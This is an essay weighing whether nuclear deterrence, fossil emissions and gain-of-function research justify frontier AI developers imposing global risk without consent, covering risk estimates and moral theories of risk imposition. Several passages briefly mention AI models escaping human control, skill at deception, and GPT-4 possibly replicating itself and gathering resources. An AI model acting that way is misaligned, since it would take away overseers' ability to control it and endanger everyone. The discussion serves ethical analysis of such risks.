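# Nuclear deterrence, fossil emissions and gain-of-function research as precedents for imposing global risk without consent

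## The argument from precedent and what it would have to show

In debates about artificial intelligence, the argument from precedent is that a new global risk is permissible because people already impose comparable risks on the whole world, and the world tolerates them. The candidate precedents are nuclear deterrence, fossil emissions and gain-of-function research on pathogens. Each is a case of risk imposition, which means exposing another person to a chance of harm through one's own activity, whether or not the harm occurs. The new risk comes from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some researchers, including some who work for these companies, think such models could escape human control and kill most or all people.

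In 2023 more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to an article in The Nation that disputed the danger. The signatories wanted the risk reduced and did not claim permission to impose it. But the comparison is easily extended to argue that if states may keep arsenals that could end civilisation, a company may train a model that could do the same. Critics reject this argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wrote that no private company, including the one he was joining, should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

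### The three practices

Nuclear deterrence means preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states practise it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on high operational alert, nearly all Russian or American. The threat is credible only if the state might carry it out, so deterrence carries some chance of nuclear war by decision, miscalculation or accident. A war would kill people in the target countries directly. It could also harm third parties, people who belong to none of the states or organisations that create the risk, because smoke from burning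 cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests on continents where no bomb fell.

Far more people are responsible for fossil emissions than for nuclear deterrence. Power stations, factories, vehicles and households burn coal, oil and gas, and the carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted anywhere adds to warming everywhere. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide for 2026, or 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide including deforestation and other changes in land use. China accounts for 32% of the fossil total, the United States for 13%, India for 8% and the European Union for 6%. Land and oceans have absorbed about half of all human emissions over the past decade. The rest has stayed in the air, where the concentration of carbon dioxide is now 54% above its pre-industrial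 level. The harms include heat, drought, flooded coasts and failed crops, and much of this is already happening, unlike nuclear war. Abrupt changes that no one could reverse are also possible, though less certain.

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Much of it threatens nobody, and the dispute concerns work that could start a pandemic. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the dangerous kind by two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, widening its host range and recreating an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". A small number of laboratories do such work, with public or private money. An infected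 technician, a leak or a theft could release the pathogen, and one that spreads easily between people would reach countries that had no part in funding the work. Researchers do the work because they expect it to help against natural outbreaks. The infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the United States less prepared.

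### The argument, premise by premise

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the intuition that the argument from precedent has to overcome. A taxi driver, held up by an opening bridge, asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. It would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger declines. The driver at least asked, Häggström remarks, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company's models may put at risk. A defender of the company can answer that presidents, oil firms and virologists did not ask either. Spelled out, the answer runs:

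1. Nuclear deterrence, fossil emissions and some gain-of-function research expose all humanity to possible catastrophe (exposure).
2. Humanity has not consented to them (no consent).
3. These practices are nevertheless accepted (acceptance).
4. Whatever is accepted is permissible (permissibility).
5. Frontier AI development is relevantly similar to them (similarity).

Therefore frontier AI development is permissible, even though the people it exposes have not consented.

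The argument depends on the no-consent premise, even though that premise looks like a concession. If humanity had agreed to nuclear deterrence, deterrence would not be a precedent for a developer who has not asked for consent.

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, described a close relative of this reasoning, which he called the sheer size fallacy: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, so they should accept Y. He objects that comparing two risks can guide a decision directly only if both are options in that decision. Someone choosing a pesticide has to compare it with other pesticides, or with using none. The greater danger of lightning is irrelevant, because no choice of pesticide will abolish lightning. Much of this objection also applies to the argument from precedent. Permitting AI would not eliminate nuclear arsenals, so the world would bear the new risk on top of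 the old ones.

Hansson's complaint does not apply to a version of the argument that uses the precedents to test consistency. In this version, anyone who condemns the AI developer must explain why the nuclear state or the airline passenger should not be condemned too. That demand is fair, but it does not show that the AI developer's conduct is permissible. A critic can also meet it by condemning all of them, as those who regard the three practices as widespread wrongs do.

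### Four senses of "accepted"

The argument is valid only if "accepted" means the same thing in the acceptance premise and the permissibility premise. The word can mean at least four things: that a practice is carried out, tolerated, lawful, or justified to the people exposed to its risks.

Warhead counts and emission figures show that somebody carries on a practice, but not what anyone else thinks of it. Häggström gives an extreme example. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. In a 1946 report on the question, three physicists still called for more work on it. People outside the secret project can hardly have tolerated that risk, because they did not know of it.

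Toleration requires that people know about a practice and let it continue. Showing it takes evidence of what they know and what they could do about it, and the argument must specify who is doing the tolerating. In May 2026, governments reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed for the third time running to agree on a text. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said afterwards that most countries were working in good faith for disarmament and that a "small handful" of nuclear-armed states and some allies were frustrating them (Geo News, 2026). Shelden speaks for a campaign, but toleration by nine governments still differs from toleration by everybody else. People also tolerate some risks and refuse others of the same size. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026),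 a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for deep uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. This is a journalist's observation, not a survey, but it makes it hard to treat toleration of one risk as general permission for risks of that size.

A practice is lawful if no legal rule in force forbids it, even if the government disapproves of it. The American policy on gain-of-function research, which the administration released on 28 July 2026 according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that research whose risks clearly outweigh its benefits should not happen anywhere "in any circumstance". But the policy prohibits only federal funding. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American institutions would take further legislation. Until then, the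 policy's ban does not cover privately funded experiments, including those the government considers indefensible.

A risk is justified to the people exposed to it when each of them has good reason to accept it, given what they stand to lose and gain. Hansson also argues that people seldom accept a risk by itself; they accept a package that contains the risk, its benefits and whatever else bears on the choice. The packages differ from person to person. An American may get protection from American warheads along with the danger, while a farmer in Zambia bears some of the danger and it is disputed whether she gets any of the protection.

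Each move from one sense to another therefore needs separate evidence, and inferring that a practice is justified because it is lawful has been especially unreliable. From the 1920s refiners added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and car exhaust spread the lead through the air everyone breathed. Physicians objected within a few years, but leaded petrol remained common and lawful in most of the world for half a century. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Lead damages children's brains, and nobody now thinks that decades of lawful sale made it all right to expose them. Slavery, a far graver wrong, was also once common and lawful.

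If "accepted" means practised, the acceptance premise is obviously true, but the permissibility premise is false, as leaded petrol shows. If it means justified to those exposed, the permissibility premise becomes plausible, but the acceptance premise becomes the claim that critics of the three practices deny. "Tolerated" and "lawful" are intermediate meanings. Long toleration would be evidence of justification to the extent that people understood the risk and were free to end it, and a law would be evidence to the extent that it was passed by representatives of everyone it affected.

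### Consent and acquiescence

The argument is appealing partly because it treats acceptance as a substitute for consent, even though one of its premises is that consent was absent. Whether that substitution is legitimate depends on which kind of consent is missing.

Actual consent is agreement that a person, or a state through its own procedures, has given. The taxi passengers could have given it. This standard is very hard to meet for a risk to all humanity because, as Häggström notes, giving every individual a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed. Even a perfect election of that kind would bind only the country that held it, whereas a treaty can bind many. The NPT is the best candidate for actual consent in the nuclear case because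 almost every state has joined it, with Israel, India and Pakistan as notable exceptions. But SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes its core as a bargain in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. Agreeing to forgo nuclear weapons on that condition falls short of agreeing to live indefinitely with the risk from other states' weapons.

Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct, such as staying in a country, using a product or not objecting. A motorist who knows about climate change and still fills the tank might be said to give it. Acquiescence is putting up with a practice without agreeing to it, often because one cannot stop it. The two can look identical, since in both cases people may carry on as before, but they differ in whether the person had a real alternative. Hansson allows for both when he writes that circumstances force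 some large risks on us while we choose others for their benefits.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions, such as full information. Its force comes from the reasons that would lead them to agree, and the result depends heavily on the conditions. Someone who imagines a world without nuclear weapons as peaceful will reach a different answer from someone who imagines a conventional third world war. Even if people never actually consented to nuclear deterrence, a defender could still claim that they would have under the right conditions. An AI developer could try the same defence, but would have to show what informed people would say about AI, because the precedent of deterrence would not establish that.

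### The opposite mistake

Opponents of AI development can make the reverse mistake by treating the campaigns, lawsuits and failed treaty reviews as proof that the three practices are wrong, and that AI development is therefore wrong too. Opposition to a practice shows that its acceptance is incomplete, not that the objectors are right. For example, people contest both gain-of-function experiments and the restrictions on them. If controversy proved wrongness, it would be equally wrong to fund the research and to stop funding it. Hansson's list accordingly includes both the sheer size fallacy and its converse.

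### What could settle each premise

Different premises need different kinds of evidence. Evidence about exposure comes from climate science, virology, accident records and estimates of the chance of war. Treaties and votes can show whether anyone actually consented, and people's conduct is relevant to tacit consent if they could have avoided the risk. Acceptance can mean that people tolerate the risk, which surveys and behaviour help to show, or that imposing it is lawful, which depends on court rulings and regulations. None of this evidence can establish the permissibility premise, which is a moral claim and needs a theory of when one person may put another at risk. Judges and legislators do sometimes give reasons that anyone developing such a theory should take seriously.

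The precedents have to be compared with AI in detail, and there are reasons to doubt that they are similar enough. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, contrasts AI with climate change, which people can track with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, and which international institutions already address. Russell and Carlsmith both object specifically to private companies imposing the risk. If it matters morally whether a company or a state imposes it, an AI company could not rely on nuclear deterrence as a precedent, even if deterrence were fully justified. It would have to look to oil producers or privately funded laboratories instead.

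## How large the imposed risks are and how they are estimated

The exposure premise holds even if the risks are tiny, so their size needs separate evidence. A critic could consistently accept a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and reject a one-in-a-hundred chance. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but the world has had no large nuclear exchange and no AI catastrophe, and scientists disagree about whether a laboratory has ever started a pandemic. Researchers therefore ask experts for their judgement, or break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each.

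### The yearly chance of nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. It was the largest survey of nuclear specialists on this question. The median estimate was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the American public. Spread over the 21 years from the survey to 2045, these figures come to about 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year.

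The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys, so the forecasts were made with some care. But the middle half of the specialists' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and a third of all participants gave at least one forecast that the researchers dropped as incoherent. Few of the specialists came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

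Other forecasts vary as much. In 2005, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, even one with a single bomb, at 20%, or 2.2% a year. In 2022, a dozen specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity at about 0.11% a year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists forecasts from autumn 2022. One forecasting group put the chance of a Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within twelve months at 16%, and six weeks later another put it at 5%.

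Eight decades of peace between nuclear powers do little to narrow the range of estimates. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall, 2007) argues that this is far too short a time to reveal the true probability. A simple calculation supports this. If the yearly risk had been 1% since August 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 44%. At 0.1% it would have been 92%. Neither outcome would be surprising, so we cannot tell from the record which rate is closer to the truth. The record is evidence against much higher rates, since at 3% a year the chance would have been only about 8%.

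### How a small yearly risk accumulates

If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1% yearly risk adds up to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, over 50 years. Rendall thinks 1% a year is a reasonable guess for the Cold War, and notes that at this rate the cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years. The median specialist's 0.24% a year gives between 11% and 12% over 50 years, and the median superforecaster's 0.05% gives about 2%.

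The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption is quite true of nuclear war, where the danger is concentrated in crises. Rendall cites President Kennedy's estimate that the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. The median specialist in the 2024 survey thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

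Uncertainty about *p* also changes the estimate of long-term risk. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% has an average estimate of 1%, but should put the 50-year risk at about 33%, rather than the 39% implied by a known yearly risk of 1%. The correction is modest here but becomes large when the main question is whether the danger exists at all, as with AI.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

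In the worst published estimates of nuclear war, hunger kills far more people than the bombs, because soot from burning cities rises above the rain that would wash it out and blocks sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) used linked models of climate, crops and fisheries to simulate six wars producing between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, including about 360 million killed by the weapons themselves. To estimate famine deaths, they assumed that international food trade would stop and calculated how many people each country could keep alive with the food it had.

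Most of the victims would be bystanders. The United States and Russia together have fewer than 500 million people, so even if all of them died, about nine in ten of the dead would be from other countries. According to *No Place to Hide?*, the countries most exposed to direct attack are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Southern Hemisphere might fare better.

The effects after the fires depend on how much soot they produce and how high it rises. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these death tolls with the work of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted less soot, less dispersal and milder effects. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories mostly find severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it. He suspects the weapons laboratories of serving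 their institutional interests, though he grants that neither side has been politically neutral. Possible bias is a reason to want independent checks, but it cannot show whose fire model is right.

Congress asked for such a check, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well but know much less about urban fires, ecosystems and how societies would react. Because these uncertainties compound from one step to the next, it concluded that nobody can precisely quantify the outcome of a given war. Its largest scenario used 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in Xia and colleagues' largest. The figure of 5 billion, which the committee did not dismiss, is therefore best read as the outcome of a very large war in which the fires are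 as severe as the university modellers expect.

Later studies estimate further harms from nuclear war but do not test the soot estimates, the weakest part of the calculation. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates skin cancer deaths after wars producing 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. A Penn State University crop study, reported by Firstpost, also starts with soot from firestorms. If the soot estimates are too high, the estimates of harm will be too. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

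### Warming and its tail

Fossil emissions are certain to cause some harm. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out their pledges in full. The programme reports levels that warming has about a two-in-three chance of staying below, so even if the emissions forecasts are right, there is about a one-in-three chance of more warming than it projects.

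Much of that uncertainty concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. If the remaining 10% is split evenly above and below that range, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. In 2025, the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues argued that sensitivity is about 4.5°C.

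The high tail is longer than the low one because sensitivity is a fraction: the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, divided by the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If these are 3.9 and 1.3 watts per square metre, sensitivity is 3°C. If the planet sheds 0.5 watts more per degree, sensitivity falls to 2.2°C, but if it sheds 0.5 watts less, sensitivity rises to 4.9°C. The present carbon dioxide concentration, 54% above the pre-industrial level, already has about 62% of the warming effect of a doubling. If it stayed there, carbon dioxide alone would eventually cause about 1.9°C of warming at a sensitivity of 3°C, and 3.1°C at a sensitivity of 5°C.

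Death tolls are much less certain than temperatures. R. Daniel Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reached 4.1°C, and about 9 million if it stopped at 2.4°C. Current policies lead to warming somewhere between the two. He counted only deaths caused directly by temperature changes, leaving out floods, crop failure and war, so his figures could well be too low. No comparable estimate exists of deaths if climate sensitivity turned out to be 5°C or more.

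### Lipsitch and Inglesby against Fouchier

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory in Rotterdam had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for people in influenza research. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby estimated the danger of such work. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide.

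For the first number, they used records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from simulations of outbreaks. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimated that a pandemic could kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, depending mostly on how lethal the new strain was. At the top of both ranges, the expected toll is 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Ten laboratories working for 50 years would have a 5% to 39% chance of starting at least one pandemic.

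Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that his laboratory would likely start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That is a yearly risk of about 3 in 100 billion, between 3 million and 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

Most of this gap comes from the choice of comparison. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated Fouchier's laboratory as a typical high-containment laboratory. Fouchier thought this was misleading because his staff handled infected animals in sealed cabinets, were vaccinated against H5N1, and would get antiviral drugs and go into isolation after an exposure. None of the four infections in the American records involved influenza. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well between people. Each point is a fair reason to estimate a below-average risk.

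An estimate as low as once in 33 billion years also requires the safeguards to fail independently. If one barrier fails once in a thousand years and another fails on one in a thousand of those occasions, both fail together once in a million years. But a careless worker, a false vaccination record or a manager who hides an accident can defeat several barriers at once. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that as estimates become very small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation soon matters more than the result. If there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is correct in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100 million a year, some 300 times his estimate.

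Lipsitch and Inglesby could still be wrong, since their own figure depends on four infections with other microbes. But viruses do escape from laboratories. SARS infected workers in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escapes spread to other people. The influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was so similar to strains from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The American government commissioned a full assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which mostly compared the risks of different experiments because the data on accidents were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities.

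### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Estimates for AI have even less evidence behind them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at deception or at designing weapons. Five risks stayed above 10% even assuming practical safeguards were in place.

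"Catastrophe" here includes both more than a million deaths and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so an expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give the same answer as one who expected mass death. The figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the nuclear survey reported medians. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

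Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from an inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

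*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reason to side with the superforecasters. People who expect more biological catastrophes also tend to expect more AI and nuclear ones, which suggests a general pessimism. Pessimists may be especially likely to become specialists in catastrophe, whereas optimists have no obvious advantage in forecasting tournaments. Nuclear specialists may be unusually pessimistic for the same reason. But forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not be as accurate about an unprecedented technology.

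None of these surveys can draw on the kind of evidence Lipsitch and Inglesby had. Companies and researchers have recorded AI systems misbehaving, but nobody knows what fraction of such incidents would grow into a catastrophe, whereas epidemiologists know roughly what fraction of infections start an outbreak. There is also no agreed model of how an incident would lead to a catastrophe. Testing is of limited help because, as Häggström points out, developers keep discovering new capabilities for months after a release. He says there is no reliable estimate of the risk from releasing a new model, yet he judges the overall risk of extinction from AI to be well into double-digit percentages. These positions are compatible, but the second is then a personal judgement that others need not share.

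Häggström also applies this reasoning about accumulating risk to AI. If each new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, extinction would become more likely than not after a few dozen releases (35, by the formula). This assumes that the risks are independent. If the real uncertainty is whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, a run of safe releases would be some evidence that it can, and the total risk would be lower. That evidence would be weak if later models were much more capable than earlier ones.

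### The physicists who checked their own bomb

All these estimates raise the question of who should make them. In 1942, the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He thought it might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen. Other physicists on the project soon found reasons to think this impossible. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in the 1946 report, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico. They calculated that, at any temperature, the heated air would lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out.

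Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the physics convincing but points out that the report gives no probability estimate. The report also leaves open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce that number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up and that it was far too large.

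If Compton meant what he said, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, as well as a chance of losing every later generation. Wartime secrecy kept him from consulting anyone outside the project. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but the people running the project also decided how much risk was acceptable, without a number they could defend.

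Something similar happened in the open half a century later, so secrecy was not the whole problem. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started a new particle collider, physicists assessed whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They thought the theoretical case against this was compelling. They also used the survival of the Moon to put an upper limit on the risk, and said that even an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. Kent wants society to agree on acceptable limits in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

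Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 to the Manhattan Project's decision to go ahead with its test. OpenAI released the model even though its technical report concluded only that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that more research was needed.

### The estimates side by side

The probabilities in this table cover different events and periods, so they cannot be used to rank the four practices. The third-party shares are based on the assumption that deaths outside the target area are roughly proportional to population.

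| Practice | Probability | Severity | Victims who are third parties | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | About 0.05% to 0.5% a year for a war that kills over 10 million (Williams and colleagues); 1% a year as a guess for the Cold War (Rendall) | 10 million to over 5 billion deaths | About nine in ten in the worst US–Russian famine; far fewer if little soot rises | Judgement for the chance of war; good climate models, but weak models of fire and famine |
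| Fossil emissions | Some harm is certain; about 5% for a climate sensitivity above 5°C | Roughly 9 to 83 million deaths from temperature alone by 2100 (Bressler); no good estimate for the tail | Few among the living, since nearly everyone emits something; all future victims not yet born | Strong for warming, moderate for the tail, weak for deaths |
| Gain-of-function research | 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year (Lipsitch and Inglesby); about 3 in 100 billion a year (Fouchier) | 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths | About 96% if the work is American | A few recorded accidents, and a dispute over whether they apply |
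| Frontier AI development | 0.38% to 3% for extinction by 2100; 21.5% by 2030 for a catastrophe defined much more broadly (Saeri and colleagues) | From a $100 billion loss to the death of everyone | Nearly all | Opinion only, and sensitive to wording |

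## When imposing a risk without consent is wrong

The size of a risk is not enough to decide whether anyone may impose it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that risking your own life to make a fortune differs morally from risking somebody else's, even if the odds are identical. The obvious difference is consent, but nobody can get consent for every risk. If each exposed person had a veto, you could stop your neighbour from driving through your town, and she could stop you from heating your house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Flying would end too, because aircraft occasionally crash onto people who never agreed to that risk. Häggström adds that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War.

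If people had no veto over the risks others impose on them, and no other rule replaced it, anyone could risk anyone else's life. Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it, a question he calls the exemption problem. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007), he finds no satisfactory solution in the common versions of the standard moral theories.

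### Expected value

The simplest answer gives no one a veto. Each possible harm and benefit is multiplied by its probability, and imposing the risk is acceptable if the total benefits are larger than the total harms. If about 300 people a year will die on a region's roads when seat belts are compulsory, and 400 when they are optional, Hansson accepts that expected value is a safe guide for anyone who wants fewer deaths. With so many accidents, chance averages out, and the law will save about 100 people a year. But Hansson argues that the effects of a nuclear war would not average out, even if people made every decision in the world by expected value.

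Judging risks by expected value can be unfair even where the averages are reliable. In one of Hansson's cases, a chemical plant has a gas leak that only one available repairman can fix. If he is sent in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the gas is vented instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected death toll is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he does not, so sending him is the better choice by expected value. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

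The economist John Harsanyi's work suggests a defence based on hypothetical consent. If the 10,001 people affected did not know who they would turn out to be, and had an equal chance of being anyone, sending the repairman would give each of them about a 0.009% chance of death, while venting the gas would give each about 0.1%. All of them would agree to send him. But the actual repairman knows who he is, and can reply that he never agreed to this. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their position, but he gave them no probabilities and concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Hypothetical consent by itself gives no reason to prefer one kind of ignorance to the other.

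### Nozick on compensation and fear

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) starts from individual rights, which he pictures as a boundary around each person, and asks why people should not be allowed to cross it whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. His most interesting answer is that people fear some acts even when they know they will be compensated. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month afraid. Even if he pays his victims for their fear as well as their injuries, a system that allows such assaults will frighten many people who are never attacked, and nobody will compensate them. A warning that someone may take your car for a while, with full compensation, would not have this effect. Nozick concludes that a society may prohibit acts people fear even when the person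 responsible would pay compensation.

Nozick also explains why society should not prohibit every act that lacks prior consent. Sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance, or finding and asking him would cost more than the act is worth. In those cases Nozick leans towards allowing acts that people do not fear, provided that whoever does them pays for any damage. A small enough chance of harm may frighten nobody, even if the harm itself would. This plausibly explains why people may drive without the consent of everyone they put at risk.

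A rule that permits harm if the victims are compensated is harder to apply to a global catastrophe. Nozick notes that such a rule in effect forbids injuries that cannot be compensated. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick also considers paying everyone for bearing the risk itself, which would avoid this problem, but he thinks calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive.

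Fear is also a weak basis for prohibition, as Nozick partly concedes. He wonders whether people who grew up among frequent random assaults might come to tolerate them as normal. If so, fear would not be a deep explanation of why assault should be illegal. Most people alive today have never known a world without nuclear weapons, and their calm may show only that they are used to the weapons. The argument is also hard to apply to dangers people have never heard of and so do not fear.

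### Thomson on claims against risk

Perhaps imposing a risk violates a right even if nobody is afraid and nothing goes wrong. Nozick asked how improbable a rights violation must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates rights, and he doubted that any threshold could be principled. Traditional rights theories count stealing a penny as a violation, so they set no minimum size for certain harms, and it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* lists other philosophers who shared Nozick's doubts.

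In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) accepts that we have claims against others that they not cause us harm, and asks whether we also have claims that they not impose risks of harm. In her example, a landowner clearing his land throws a log onto the highway. A man who walks there every morning sees it in time and does not trip. If the landowner infringed this man's claim by putting him at risk, he may also have infringed the claim of someone who was in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans, which Thomson would rather not accept. Limiting the claim to high risks would require deciding how high a risk must be. There is also no single harm whose risk we could measure, since the walker might have suffered a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

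Thomson's alternative explains the wrong without assuming that people have a claim against having risks imposed on them. If I play Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the chamber is empty, I have not harmed him, but I still acted wrongly because I imposed a high risk on him and nothing in the circumstances justified it.

On this view, the wrong has surprisingly little to do with the victim. Smith, in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, observes that in a case of this kind the person at risk, or a bystander, could justifiably have used even extreme force to prevent the act. A natural explanation is that the person at risk has a right not to be put at risk. Sune Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to keep such a right without forbidding ordinary life. Either the right applies only above some threshold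 of risk, or others may infringe it but then owe compensation. The threshold still needs a principled basis, and compensation fails in the worst catastrophes.

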